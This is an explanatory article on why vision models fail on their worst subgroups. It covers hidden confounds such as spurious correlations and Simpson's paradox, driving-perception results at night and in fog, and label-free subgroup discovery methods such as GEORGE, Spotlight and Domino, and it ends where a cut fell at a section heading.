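# Finding the hidden causes of worst-subgroup failures in vision models

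## What are worst subgroups and hidden confounds?

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a judgement about it. A classifier returns a label, such as "landbird", and an object detector returns a list of objects with a box around each. Developers usually measure a model's quality by its average score on test images not used in training. That average can be high even when the model fails badly on a subgroup, which is a subset of the data whose members share a property a person can recognise. Examples include small objects in fog and, in one well-known case, chest X-rays of patients with untreated collapsed lungs. Many researchers call a subgroup a "slice".

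The subgroup on which a model does worst is hard to find because developers annotate what they expect to matter, and the failing images may share a property that nobody annotated. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, makes this point about the records that hospitals have at hand. Even when a subgroup is labeled, the failure is hard to explain because the label may not identify its cause. For example, images taken in fog differ from images taken in clear weather in other ways besides the fog, and one of those differences may cause the failure.

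### How a good average leaves room for failure

Training starts from a collection of images with their correct labels. The network makes a prediction for each image, and a loss function turns the prediction into a number that is larger the worse the prediction is. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal weights, in many small steps, to bring down the average loss over all *n* training images:

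$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its label and ℓ for the loss. The formula has no term for subgroups, but anyone who sorts the images into subgroups can write the same average as

$$\sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

where subgroup *g* has *n<sub>g</sub>* images and an average loss of *L<sub>g</sub>*. A subgroup with 1% of the images therefore carries 1% of the weight. A change to the network that makes things much worse for that 1% still lowers the total, provided it makes things slightly better for everybody else.

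Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever subgroup the model handles worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; P\big(f(x) = y \mid x \in g\big)$$

To measure worst-group accuracy, a tester computes the fraction of correct answers in each subgroup and reports the lowest. *No Subclass Left Behind*, by Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, calls this robust accuracy. The calculation requires a group label for every test image, which records the subgroup the image belongs to. It covers only the subgroups that somebody has listed, so a model can have excellent worst-group accuracy on one list and terrible worst-group accuracy on another.

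### Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers test many of their methods on two datasets whose worst subgroups they know in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all the rest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 5% in front of a forest, and the proportions are reversed for landbirds.

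CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The model has to decide whether the person's hair is blond, and the complicating attribute is gender. (An attribute is a named property of an image or object; occlusion, distance and clothing colour are others.) Nobody arranged this correlation: the photographs came that way. Crossing two labels with two attribute values gives each dataset four subgroups, with sizes that *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists:

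| Dataset | Subgroup | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
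| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly, but it would get every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. CelebA is less extreme, because gender alone does not determine hair colour. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men, so a male face is strong evidence against blond hair, but most women are not blond either.

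Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, on each dataset in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds test set deliberately has equal numbers of each bird on each background, so Sagawa and colleagues calculated the average by weighting the four subgroups' results by their shares of the training set. The worst-group figure for CelebA is based on only 180 blond men, of whom the network classified 74 correctly. A handful of photographs could therefore change it by a few points, but that uncertainty is small compared with the gap of more than 50 points between average and worst-group accuracy.

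These networks had fitted their training images almost perfectly, including the rare ones, so their training accuracy did not reveal the failure. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the Waterbirds data, average test accuracy was already 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst subgroup was about 7% on both training and test data. A plausible explanation is that the network learns the background rule early and then memorises the exceptions, but memorising 56 particular birds does little to help it classify new ones.

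### Why a subgroup fails

A spurious correlation is an association between an image property and the label that holds in the training data but not in general, such as the one between background and bird type in Waterbirds. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated cue that a model has learned to rely on. A model can be trained on a dataset that contains a spurious correlation without relying on it, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

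Some spurious correlations come from the world and others from the way people collected the data, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). For example, waterbirds really do spend more time on water, but the copyright tag in the corner of many horse pictures reflects nothing about horses. Delzer and Bender (2026) recall in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that an image classifier came to recognise horses by this tag. Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the task, since a model that is supposed to name the habitat should use the background.

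Models learn such cues even when the bird is in plain view because the training images come with labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Training can therefore produce any rule that lowers the loss. According to the survey, it tends to favour whichever cue is easier to learn, and it favours the spurious cue more when the relevant features are noisier.

A model can fail on a subgroup for reasons other than a missing or reversed shortcut. The subgroup may be rare, so that it barely affects the average, or it may be inherently hard to classify. Sohoni and colleagues define the "inherent hardness" of a task as the lowest worst-subgroup error that any model could attain. It is high when members of a subgroup look much like members of another class. Balancing the training data better can close a gap caused by rarity, but it cannot reduce the worst-subgroup error below this minimum.

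People blame subgroup failures on rarity too readily. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that classifies X-rays of bones and joints as normal or abnormal. Its overall area under the ROC curve was 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model scored 0.98 on them, presumably because metal is hard to miss. Degenerative joint disease made up 43%, but the model scored only 0.76 on it. The signs of this disease are subtle, but the dataset's original annotation had also marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so some of the subgroup's apparent difficulty may come from poor labels.

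Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give an equation that separates several of these influences. They treat an image as a combination of core features, which belong to the object, and an attribute *a*, such as the background:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of a label given the image. On the right, the first factor is the evidence from the object itself, the second is the evidence from the attribute, and the last is how common the label is. Suppose a bird in the Waterbirds dataset is so blurred that it fits both classes equally well, which makes the first factor 1, and the background is land. Land is behind 5% of waterbirds and 74% of all birds, and 23% of all birds are waterbirds, so the probability of a waterbird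 is (0.05 / 0.74) × 0.23, or about 1.6%. The odds against it are roughly 62 to 1. For a landbird on water, the same calculation gives odds of only about 6 to 1 against. The evidence from a clear view of the bird has to overcome these odds, so we should expect waterbirds on land to have the worst accuracy of the four subgroups.

The calculation also shows that several possible causes of failure overlap in this dataset. Waterbirds on land are the rarest subgroup, they belong to the less common class, and their background suggests the wrong label. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) reports results for different strengths of the correlation between bird and background. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 84% when the correlation was 70%, 71% at 95%, and 30% at 100%. Strengthening the correlation also removes exceptions from the training set, so the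 experiment can't separate the effect of the shortcut from the effect of rarity. Even at 100%, the network wasn't relying only on the background, because it would then have scored zero. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was only 62% even at the weakest correlation tested, so something besides the link with gender must be lowering it. One candidate is wrong hair-colour labels, which the paper mentions.

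### When there are no group labels

Unlike Waterbirds and CelebA, most datasets have no group labels, and Delzer and Bender note that annotating images by hand is often infeasible. Ordinary testing also does little to expose shortcuts, because developers usually split one collection into training, validation and test images. If horse photos carry a copyright tag in the training set, they carry it in the other two sets as well, so a model that relies on the tag scores well until it is tested on images from another source.

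Subgroup discovery methods search for coherent subgroups with high error when group labels are missing. Many of them work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images. Similar images have embeddings that lie close together and form clusters. Sohoni and colleagues found that a skin-lesion classifier's embeddings separated harmless lesions photographed with a brightly coloured patch from those without one, although the labels didn't record patches.

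A classifier's answer depends on the image only through the embedding. If two subgroups of the same class had identically distributed embeddings, the model would be equally accurate on both, so subgroups with different accuracy must have differently distributed embeddings. The difference may be slight, though, and the embeddings of a small failing subgroup can still lie among many more from other subgroups.

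Researchers often use CLIP to describe what the images in a cluster have in common, since an embedding alone does not provide a description in words. CLIP is a model that places images and texts in one embedding space, so that images can be matched to descriptions. For example, the caption "a bird in a forest" lies near pictures of birds in forests.

### Confounds in training and in testing

In causal statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that many machine-learning papers use the word for the shortcut feature itself. The two meanings refer to different problems, which call for different responses.

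A training confound is a property, such as the water behind waterbirds, that correlates with the label in the training data, so the model learns it instead of the object. The defect is in the model, and it shows when swapping the background changes the model's answer.

A confound in testing is a property that correlates with a named condition in the test data and causes failures that are then blamed on the condition. For example, several gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else in a set of portraits of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia, and skin tone looked like the cause. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, noticed that hair length correlated with skin tone in these portraits, since almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. They generated artificial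 faces that varied in skin tone, hair length and gender while other features stayed roughly constant. On these faces, their two classifiers did worse on women with short hair, and skin tone had a negligible effect. They did not test the commercial systems that had prompted the debate, and their face generator sometimes added an earring or a beard, so the matching was imperfect. The errors on dark-skinned women in the portraits are still real, but the result changes their likely explanation and therefore what an engineer should try to fix.

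The same mistake is easy to make with driving data, because developers already test against a list of conditions. The list comes from the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a definition from the British standards body, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. Such a description naturally covers fog and darkness but not how large a pedestrian appears in the image, which may affect the detector more.

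Scoring a detector takes two further measures. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted region and the true one, divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A detection normally counts as right only if its IoU passes a set threshold. Average precision (AP) combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are right.

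An invented example, which uses the simpler measure of the share of objects found, shows how far a confound in testing can mislead:

| Weather | Large objects found | Small objects found | Large objects as share of all | All objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 50% | 20% | 58% |
| Fog | 85% | 40% | 80% | 76% |

The detector does worse in fog on both large and small objects, but its total score is 18 points higher in fog. The clear-weather total is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58, and the fog total is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 40 = 76. The fog total is higher because the foggy images contain mostly large objects, which are easier to detect. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the detector copes better with fog. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* discusses its role in causal inference.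 It also matters in practice. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a detector scored lower on real clear-weather images than on some bad-weather ones, and the clear images contained smaller objects.

Giving both kinds of weather the same mix of sizes removes the distortion. If the clear images also held 80% large objects, the detector would find 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82% of their objects, against 76% in fog. The 18-point advantage of fog therefore combines a 24-point gain from having more large objects with a 6-point loss from the fog itself. If both conditions had the clear-weather mix instead, the loss from fog would be 9 points, because fog affects small objects more. The choice of mix changes the size of the effect but not, in this example, its direction. The worst subgroup is small objects in fog, of which the detector finds only 40%, even though its total is higher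 in fog than in clear weather.

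## Are night, rain and fog where driving perception fails most?

The evidence mostly shows that camera-based perception is worse at night than on a clear day, as developers of driving systems commonly expect. They also expect perception to get worse in rain, snow and fog, but the evidence for those conditions is mixed. On one dataset built to study bad conditions, a detector scored far higher in fog than in clear weather.

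### Higher scores in fog than in clear weather

That dataset is ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool filmed it over several days in Switzerland, mainly in towns but also on highways and in the countryside (*ACDC*, 2021). Each bad-condition recording has only one of fog, night, rain or snow, and they kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. They also drove each route in clear daytime weather and used GPS to pair every bad-condition image with a clear one from nearly the same spot. The paired images show the same street but different traffic.

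Researchers at Bosch used ACDC to test ways of making artificial bad-weather images for training. As a benchmark, they also trained a detector, EVA-02, on real images from all the conditions, and *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* gives its AP in each. The paper also covers semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. Performance on this task is measured by mean IoU, the average of the IoU scores for each class.

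| Condition | Detection AP, trained on all conditions | Segmentation mean IoU, trained on all conditions | Segmentation mean IoU, trained on clear images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 53.0 | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| Snow | 47.0 | 82.5 | 77.0 |
| Rain | 36.1 | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| Clear | 32.3 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Night | 25.6 | 62.1 | 57.8 |

The detector scored lower than in clear weather only at night. Segmentation scores were also highest in fog and lowest at night. Training on foggy images can't explain the high fog scores, because the segmentation network in the last column trained on none and still scored about 5 points higher in fog than in clear weather. In detection, a version of EVA-02 trained only on clear and night images also scored higher in fog (46.2) than in clear weather (32.0).

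To explain the detection result, the Bosch researchers compared what the images contained. Clear images had the highest proportion of small objects and the smallest average object size. They also had more objects from categories that EVA-02 detects poorly. The researchers concluded that these differences likely contributed to the low clear-weather score. This is plausible, but they did not rescore the detector with object size held fixed, so it is unknown how much of the 21-point gap is due to size. The night images also had many objects from these categories, so darkness may not explain the whole night deficit either.

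Fog may also have ranked first partly because of the particular images used. The Bosch researchers computed these detection scores on ACDC's validation set, which has only 100 foggy images. They averaged the scores over five training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of images. Sakaridis and colleagues got a different order on the separate test set of 500 images per condition. Their best segmentation network, trained on all four bad conditions, scored 77.7 in rain, 76.3 in snow, 74.7 in fog and 65.3 at night, which puts night last again but fog third.

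A network can also score well overall in fog but poorly on people. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of another segmentation network on each condition. Its IoU for people was 53.5 in fog, compared with 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow. IoU for bicycles was also lowest in fog, even though the network's average over all classes was much better in fog than at night. They suggest that this is because fog lowers contrast and distant people and bicycles cover few pixels, but they do not separate the two effects.

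Fog can still impair detection. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues, 2021) added artificial fog to clear images from KITTI, an older driving dataset. The objects and their sizes stayed the same, but the AP of a camera detector trained on the clear images fell from 77.5 to 34.2. Artificial rain lowered it only to 69.0. A simulator allows the same kind of comparison. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on a stop sign, mostly in simulated scenes, and found that fog and a low sun impaired detection most. Detection also got worse when the sign was farther away or partly hidden.

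Adding fog to a scene therefore makes detection harder, at least when the fog is artificial. The ACDC scores instead measure how well a detector does on scenes that happened to be filmed in fog. A confound in testing may well explain fog's high score there.

### Cameras at night

The evidence that darkness impairs perception is more consistent. In the same 2021 study, Mirza and colleagues compared YOLOv3, a camera detector, with PointPillars, a lidar-only detector. Lidar measures the reflections of its own laser pulses, so it does not need daylight. They used the datasets nuScenes (Boston and Singapore), Waymo Open (United States) and A\*3D (Singapore). The scores are AP averaged over cars and pedestrians.

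| Dataset | Camera, day | Camera, night | Lidar, day | Lidar, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 66.8 | 41.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 |
| Waymo Open | 35.5 | 21.9 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| A\*3D | 68.9 | 36.5 | 60.4 | 61.6 |

At night, the camera detector lost between 38% and 47% of its daytime score, while the lidar detector did slightly better than it did by day. Mirza and colleagues suggest that sunlight adds noise to the lidar signal. Both detectors are old, but comparing them is still informative because the lidar detector serves as a rough control. If the night scenes had simply contained smaller or more distant objects, the lidar detector's score should have fallen too. It did not, which suggests that the darkness itself caused the camera detector's drop. The control is imperfect because the camera detector draws flat boxes on an image, while the lidar detector places boxes in three dimensions.

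An earlier result seems to contradict this one. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues also tested PointPillars in *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, and found that its score was 36% lower on night scenes than on the whole validation set. Two camera detectors scored 55% and 58% lower. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the choice of objects. Caesar and colleagues averaged over ten classes, including rare ones such as construction vehicles, and they note that the night scenes contain very few objects. Their scoring rule gives a class zero if the detector never gets above 10% on both precision and recall, so a class with only a handful of examples at night can pull the average down sharply. *xMUDA* (2019), which adapts segmentation models from day to night, merged the nuScenes classes into five broad ones because some had so few objects in subsets such as night. Rare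 classes may therefore have inflated the night losses of all three detectors. Even so, the camera detectors lost about 20 percentage points more than PointPillars, which uses lidar.

Rare classes matter just as much in a recent study. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American dataset, and tested them on ACDC. The detectors scored 50% to 63% lower at night than on clear BDD100K images, 19% to 35% lower in rain, 16% to 24% lower in snow and at most 3% lower in fog. These scores weight cars, buses, trucks and people equally, but the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks, against 2,000 cars and 829 people. Leaving out those 79 buses and trucks halves the night loss of YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather score, from 54% to 27%.

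All five detectors did worse on people in fog, by 9% to 13%. The average hides this loss because most detectors did better on buses and trucks, and those gains nearly cancelled the losses. The foggy images contained only 23 buses. The study's formula for a loss also replaces any improvement with zero, so the loss figures don't show where a detector did better than in clear weather.

Mahin and colleagues' design does not isolate the effect of the environment, although they write that it does. Their clear images come from the United States and the others from Switzerland, so the country, the camera and the annotators change along with the weather. Clear images from ACDC would have made a better baseline, but not a perfect one, because Sakaridis and colleagues mounted their camera outside the windshield for clear and night recordings and behind it for fog, rain and snow.

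Real rain generally hurts detection less than night does. On nuScenes, Mirza and colleagues' camera detector scored 60.2 in rain and 66.8 on dry days, while their lidar detector lost about 2 points in rain. Caesar and colleagues found losses of 10% and 6% for two of their detectors and a 3% gain for the third. Heavy rain may do more harm than these results suggest, because nuScenes counts a scene as rainy whenever there are drops on the windshield, even if the rain has stopped.

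### The low-contrast hypothesis

Darkness and fog both reduce contrast, so low contrast is an obvious possible cause when a detector misses a pedestrian. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, using video filmed from a car in Los Angeles. They manually sorted 148 pedestrians missed by Checkerboards, one of the best pedestrian detectors of the time, into groups. Many were small or partly hidden. The small ones also tended to be blurry and either too dark or too bright, so the researchers suspected that poor image quality was causing the misses.

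To check, they measured the size, blur and contrast of each detection and compared these with the detector's confidence score. Neither low contrast nor blur correlated with a low score. They concluded that small pedestrians are hard to detect because they cover few pixels. A developer who trusted the first impression might have spent months correcting exposure with little improvement.

The evidence against contrast as a major cause of the misses is stronger than the evidence for pixel count. Low contrast should have gone along with low scores if it were a major cause, and it did not. The conclusion about pixel count rests mostly on ruling out two other explanations, and small pedestrians may differ from large ones in other ways too. The contrast result does not carry over to night driving, where contrast can be far lower than in these street scenes. Checkerboards also used decision trees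 on hand-designed features, not a neural network.

### How a condition gets tied to a place

Driving datasets rarely separate a condition, such as night, from the place where it was recorded. Test cars record in long drives, each with one route, one time of day and usually one kind of weather. Caesar and colleagues cut the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes from only 84 recordings. About 12% of the annotated frames show night, so if the night drives were of ordinary length, there were only about ten of them. The dataset's night frames therefore also reflect anything peculiar to those drives, such as the district, the traffic or a dirty lens.

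Boston supplied 55% of the nuScenes frames, and three districts of Singapore supplied the rest. The two cities differ in vegetation, buildings, vehicles and road markings, and Singapore drives on the left. If most night scenes come from one city, worse performance at night could partly reflect these differences. *PreSight* (2024), which builds three-dimensional maps of a city from earlier drives, counted the night scenes when it divided nuScenes by district. Of 99 night scenes, at least 66 come from One North and Holland Village, two Singapore districts that supply less than a third of all frames. The other 33 come from Boston or Queenstown, the third Singapore district, but the count does not separate the two.

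Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, modelled how the nuScenes car behaves in different situations. By day, the car was sometimes about to stop at a stop sign and sometimes about to ignore one, but at night it was never about to do either. They suggest three possible explanations: a weakness in the car's vision, errors in the annotation of signs, or night drives through areas that have no stop signs. The third seems the most likely, because their model took much of its information about the road from the nuScenes map, which is the same by day and by night.

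For the camera detectors in nuScenes, the city itself explains little of the loss at night. Caesar and colleagues found that the two camera detectors scored only 6% and 8% lower on all Singapore scenes than on the whole validation set, and some of that small loss must come from the night scenes, most of which are in Singapore. The overlap between night and Singapore is a bigger problem for narrower questions. For example, the night scenes can't be used to test whether a detector misses stop signs in the dark, because they seem to contain no stop signs. Similarly, if a subgroup discovery method finds a cluster of failures on dark streets in Holland Village, nobody can tell from the images whether darkness or the neighbourhood is responsible.

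### The case for testing the obvious conditions

Hüger (2026), who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, argues in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* that obvious conditions such as night and bad weather still need deliberate coverage, even though the worst subgroup is often one that nobody listed. RISC, or Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, is a procedure for choosing which images to examine when there is time for only a few.

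The procedure starts from a list of dangerous conditions. In Hüger's trial, a language model proposed candidates and a manual review cut the list to those that simple measurements could detect, such as average brightness for night. Each condition *i* gets a weight that reflects how severe a missed hazard would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard it is for the detector, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. An image *x* then gets the score

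$$r(x) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x) + \lambda\, u(x)$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of a condition, and *z<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is 1 if the image shows it and 0 if not. The optional last term can add a measure of uncertainty or poor image quality. Testers examine the images with the highest scores. They also report how many images they had for each condition and say so plainly when there were too few to support a conclusion.

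Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset with a small pedestrian detector, picking 200 images each time. Of the images picked at random, 34.0% contained a "critical failure", compared with 98.5% of those picked by RISC. Most of this improvement comes from how a critical failure is defined. An image counts only if the detector missed a pedestrian in it and it shows at least one condition on the list. Since 634 of the 1,000 images showed none, only about 37% of randomly picked images could count, while every image RISC picked could. The detector was also very weak. It missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample, so almost any image with people in it contained a failure.

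The trial provides almost no evidence about night, since only 2 of the 1,000 images were dark enough to count. RISC picked both. The improvement came from pedestrians who were small, in crowds or close to vehicles that might hide them. Small pedestrians appeared in 83% of the images that RISC picked, compared with 23.5% of the random ones. Hüger acknowledges that there is too little evidence on night and glare.

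The argument for coverage still holds without the trial. On ACDC, the Bosch detector and all five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested had their lowest average scores at night, and the Bosch paper cites figures that put half of road deaths at night. Neither a search for unknown subgroups nor an average score can reveal a weakness in the dark if the collection has only two dark images. A team therefore has to collect night images on purpose, and to learn what the darkness itself does, it also needs day images from the same streets with similar traffic.

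## How can failing subgroups be found without labels for them?

Without group labels, a subgroup discovery method has to propose subgroups as well as measure the model's performance on them. It takes a trained model and a validation set, meaning images with class labels that the model did not train on, and returns a few sets of images on which the model performs poorly. Training images are little use for this because a network often makes hardly any errors on them.

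### Two conditions for a useful subgroup

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the task by two conditions. The model's average loss on the subgroup *S* must exceed its average loss on all images by a set margin ε:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y) \mid x \in S\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \varepsilon$$

The members of *S* must also be as alike as possible, so that a person can see what they share.

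The condition on loss is trivial to satisfy by itself. If a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, those 100 images form a set with 0% accuracy. But this set only restates which images failed, and does not help predict the next failure or decide what kind of image to collect.

Looking through the errors for a pattern often fails too. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) pulled out the images with the highest loss for a classifier that predicts gender from faces. They got a mix of covered faces, poor lighting, blur and heads partly out of the frame. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many of the worst images had odd labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel holding a piece of pizza.

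Similarity is harder to put into a formula because it is a human judgement, so most methods use closeness in an embedding instead. They differ mainly in which embedding they choose and how they use the model's errors.

### Clusters in the model's own embeddings

GEORGE (Sohoni et al., 2020) clusters the embeddings of the model under test. For each class, it takes the embeddings of all training and validation images, compresses them to a few dimensions with a technique that keeps neighbours together, and sorts them into clusters. Standard clustering algorithms tended to miss small clusters, which are often the failing ones, so GEORGE first splits the data too finely and then discards splits that look spurious.

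Sohoni and colleagues checked the clusters against subgroups they already knew. Precision is the share of a cluster's images that belong to the failing subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup's images that are in the cluster. Every training run produced a cluster with precision and recall at least as high as the figures below.

| Failing subgroup | Embedding | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
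|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | Model's own | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | Model's own | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | Model's own | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men | BiT | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The clusters from the model's own embeddings contained about nine in ten of the failing images, but also many other images, which made the failure look milder than it was. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 76.8% in the worst cluster but 63.3% in the true worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 56.7% and 40.3%. A developer who saw only the clusters would still have had a clear warning, because accuracy in the worst cluster was far below the average, which was above 95% on both datasets.

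BiT, in the last row, is a network trained on a very large general collection of images. Its embeddings separated blond men far better than the CelebA model's own did. On the other datasets, however, Sohoni and colleagues found that retraining helped more when the clusters came from the model's own embeddings.

GEORGE also found a subgroup that its developers had not been looking for. When it clustered harmless skin lesions photographed without a coloured patch, 70% of runs produced a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsy cases. Doctors also find these lesions hard, so a clinic that used the model for them and relied on the overall score would badly overestimate its performance.

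GEORGE clusters first and checks accuracy afterwards. Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, instead searches directly for a region of the embedding space where loss is high. It gives each image a weight that falls with the distance of its embedding *z<sub>i</sub>* from a centre μ:

$$k_i = \max\big(1 - \tau \lVert z_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\big)$$

It then moves the centre and adjusts the width, which τ controls, to make the weighted average loss as large as possible:

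$$\max_{\mu,\,\tau}\; \sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

Here *S* is a minimum total weight, not a subgroup. Without this minimum, the region would shrink onto the single worst image. d'Eon and colleagues set it to 2% of the images in their vision experiments. The search starts with a region that covers everything and gradually narrows it. To find another region, the search reduces the losses of the images in regions it has already found and starts again.

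On the gender classifier, the first five regions Spotlight found contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Spotlight did not use the age and race labels in the dataset, FairFace, but those labels confirmed that the regions differed. GEORGE's clusters for the same classifier mixed camera angles, lighting and obstructions. The researchers made most of this comparison by looking at the images themselves, which does not show whether other people would draw correct conclusions from such sets. Spotlight added little on chest X-rays of pneumonia. It found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but a plain list of the highest-loss images showed both.

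### Clustering images and errors together

Domino combines the two approaches. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe the validation set as a mixture of subgroups, each with its own typical appearance, labels and predictions. Domino represents appearance by the CLIP embedding *z<sub>i</sub>*, so it needs no access to the inside of the model. It looks for the subgroups that make the observed data most likely:

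$$\ell(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

In this formula, φ stands for everything the method estimates, and *P*(*S<sub>j</sub>*) is the share of images in subgroup *j*. The next factor models the subgroup's embeddings as a bell-shaped cloud with a centre and a spread. The last two factors are the frequencies of each true label *y* and each prediction *ŷ* within the subgroup. A standard algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between assigning each image to the subgroups in proportion to how well they fit it and recalculating every subgroup's share, centre, spread and frequencies from the images assigned to it.

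The exponent γ is the error weight. At γ = 0, Domino ignores the labels and predictions and clusters images only by appearance. If only one in ten predictions in a subgroup is "landbird", the last factor for an image that the model calls a landbird is 0.1 at γ = 1 but one ten-billionth at γ = 10, so at γ = 10 the image will almost certainly go to another subgroup. A large γ therefore produces subgroups with a single kind of outcome, such as waterbirds mistaken for landbirds, even if the images look different, while a small γ produces subgroups of images that look alike but include both successes and failures.

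Domino then captions each subgroup. It averages the CLIP embeddings of the subgroup's images and subtracts the average for the subgroup's most common class. For a subgroup of birds, this removes most of what birds have in common and leaves what distinguishes these birds from others. Domino compares the remainder with the CLIP embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest phrase.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also built the first large benchmark for such methods. It has 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known subgroup on which the model does badly. They created the failures by making a subgroup rare in the training data, correlating the label with something else, or corrupting some of a subgroup's labels. The data included celebrity faces, ImageNet photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some models were trained, and others only simulated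 errors. With the simulated ones, the researchers could be fairly sure no other failing subgroup existed.

The main measure was precision at 10. For each known subgroup, this is the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching discovered subgroup that belong to the known one. Domino identified 36% of the known subgroups, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. When every method used the same CLIP embeddings, Domino's precision on rare and mislabelled subgroups of photographs was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best.

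A much simpler baseline, which only sorted images by true label and predicted label, beat Domino on subgroups created by a correlation. This makes sense because when a model relies on one strong shortcut, most errors of a given type are images that break the correlation. In that case, collecting errors can be informative, as long as someone first separates them by type.

Depending on the type of failure, the top-ranked caption gave the correct name or a synonym for 35% to 41% of the subgroups in photographs, and at least one of the top ten did so for 49% to 57%.

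### A direction from right to wrong

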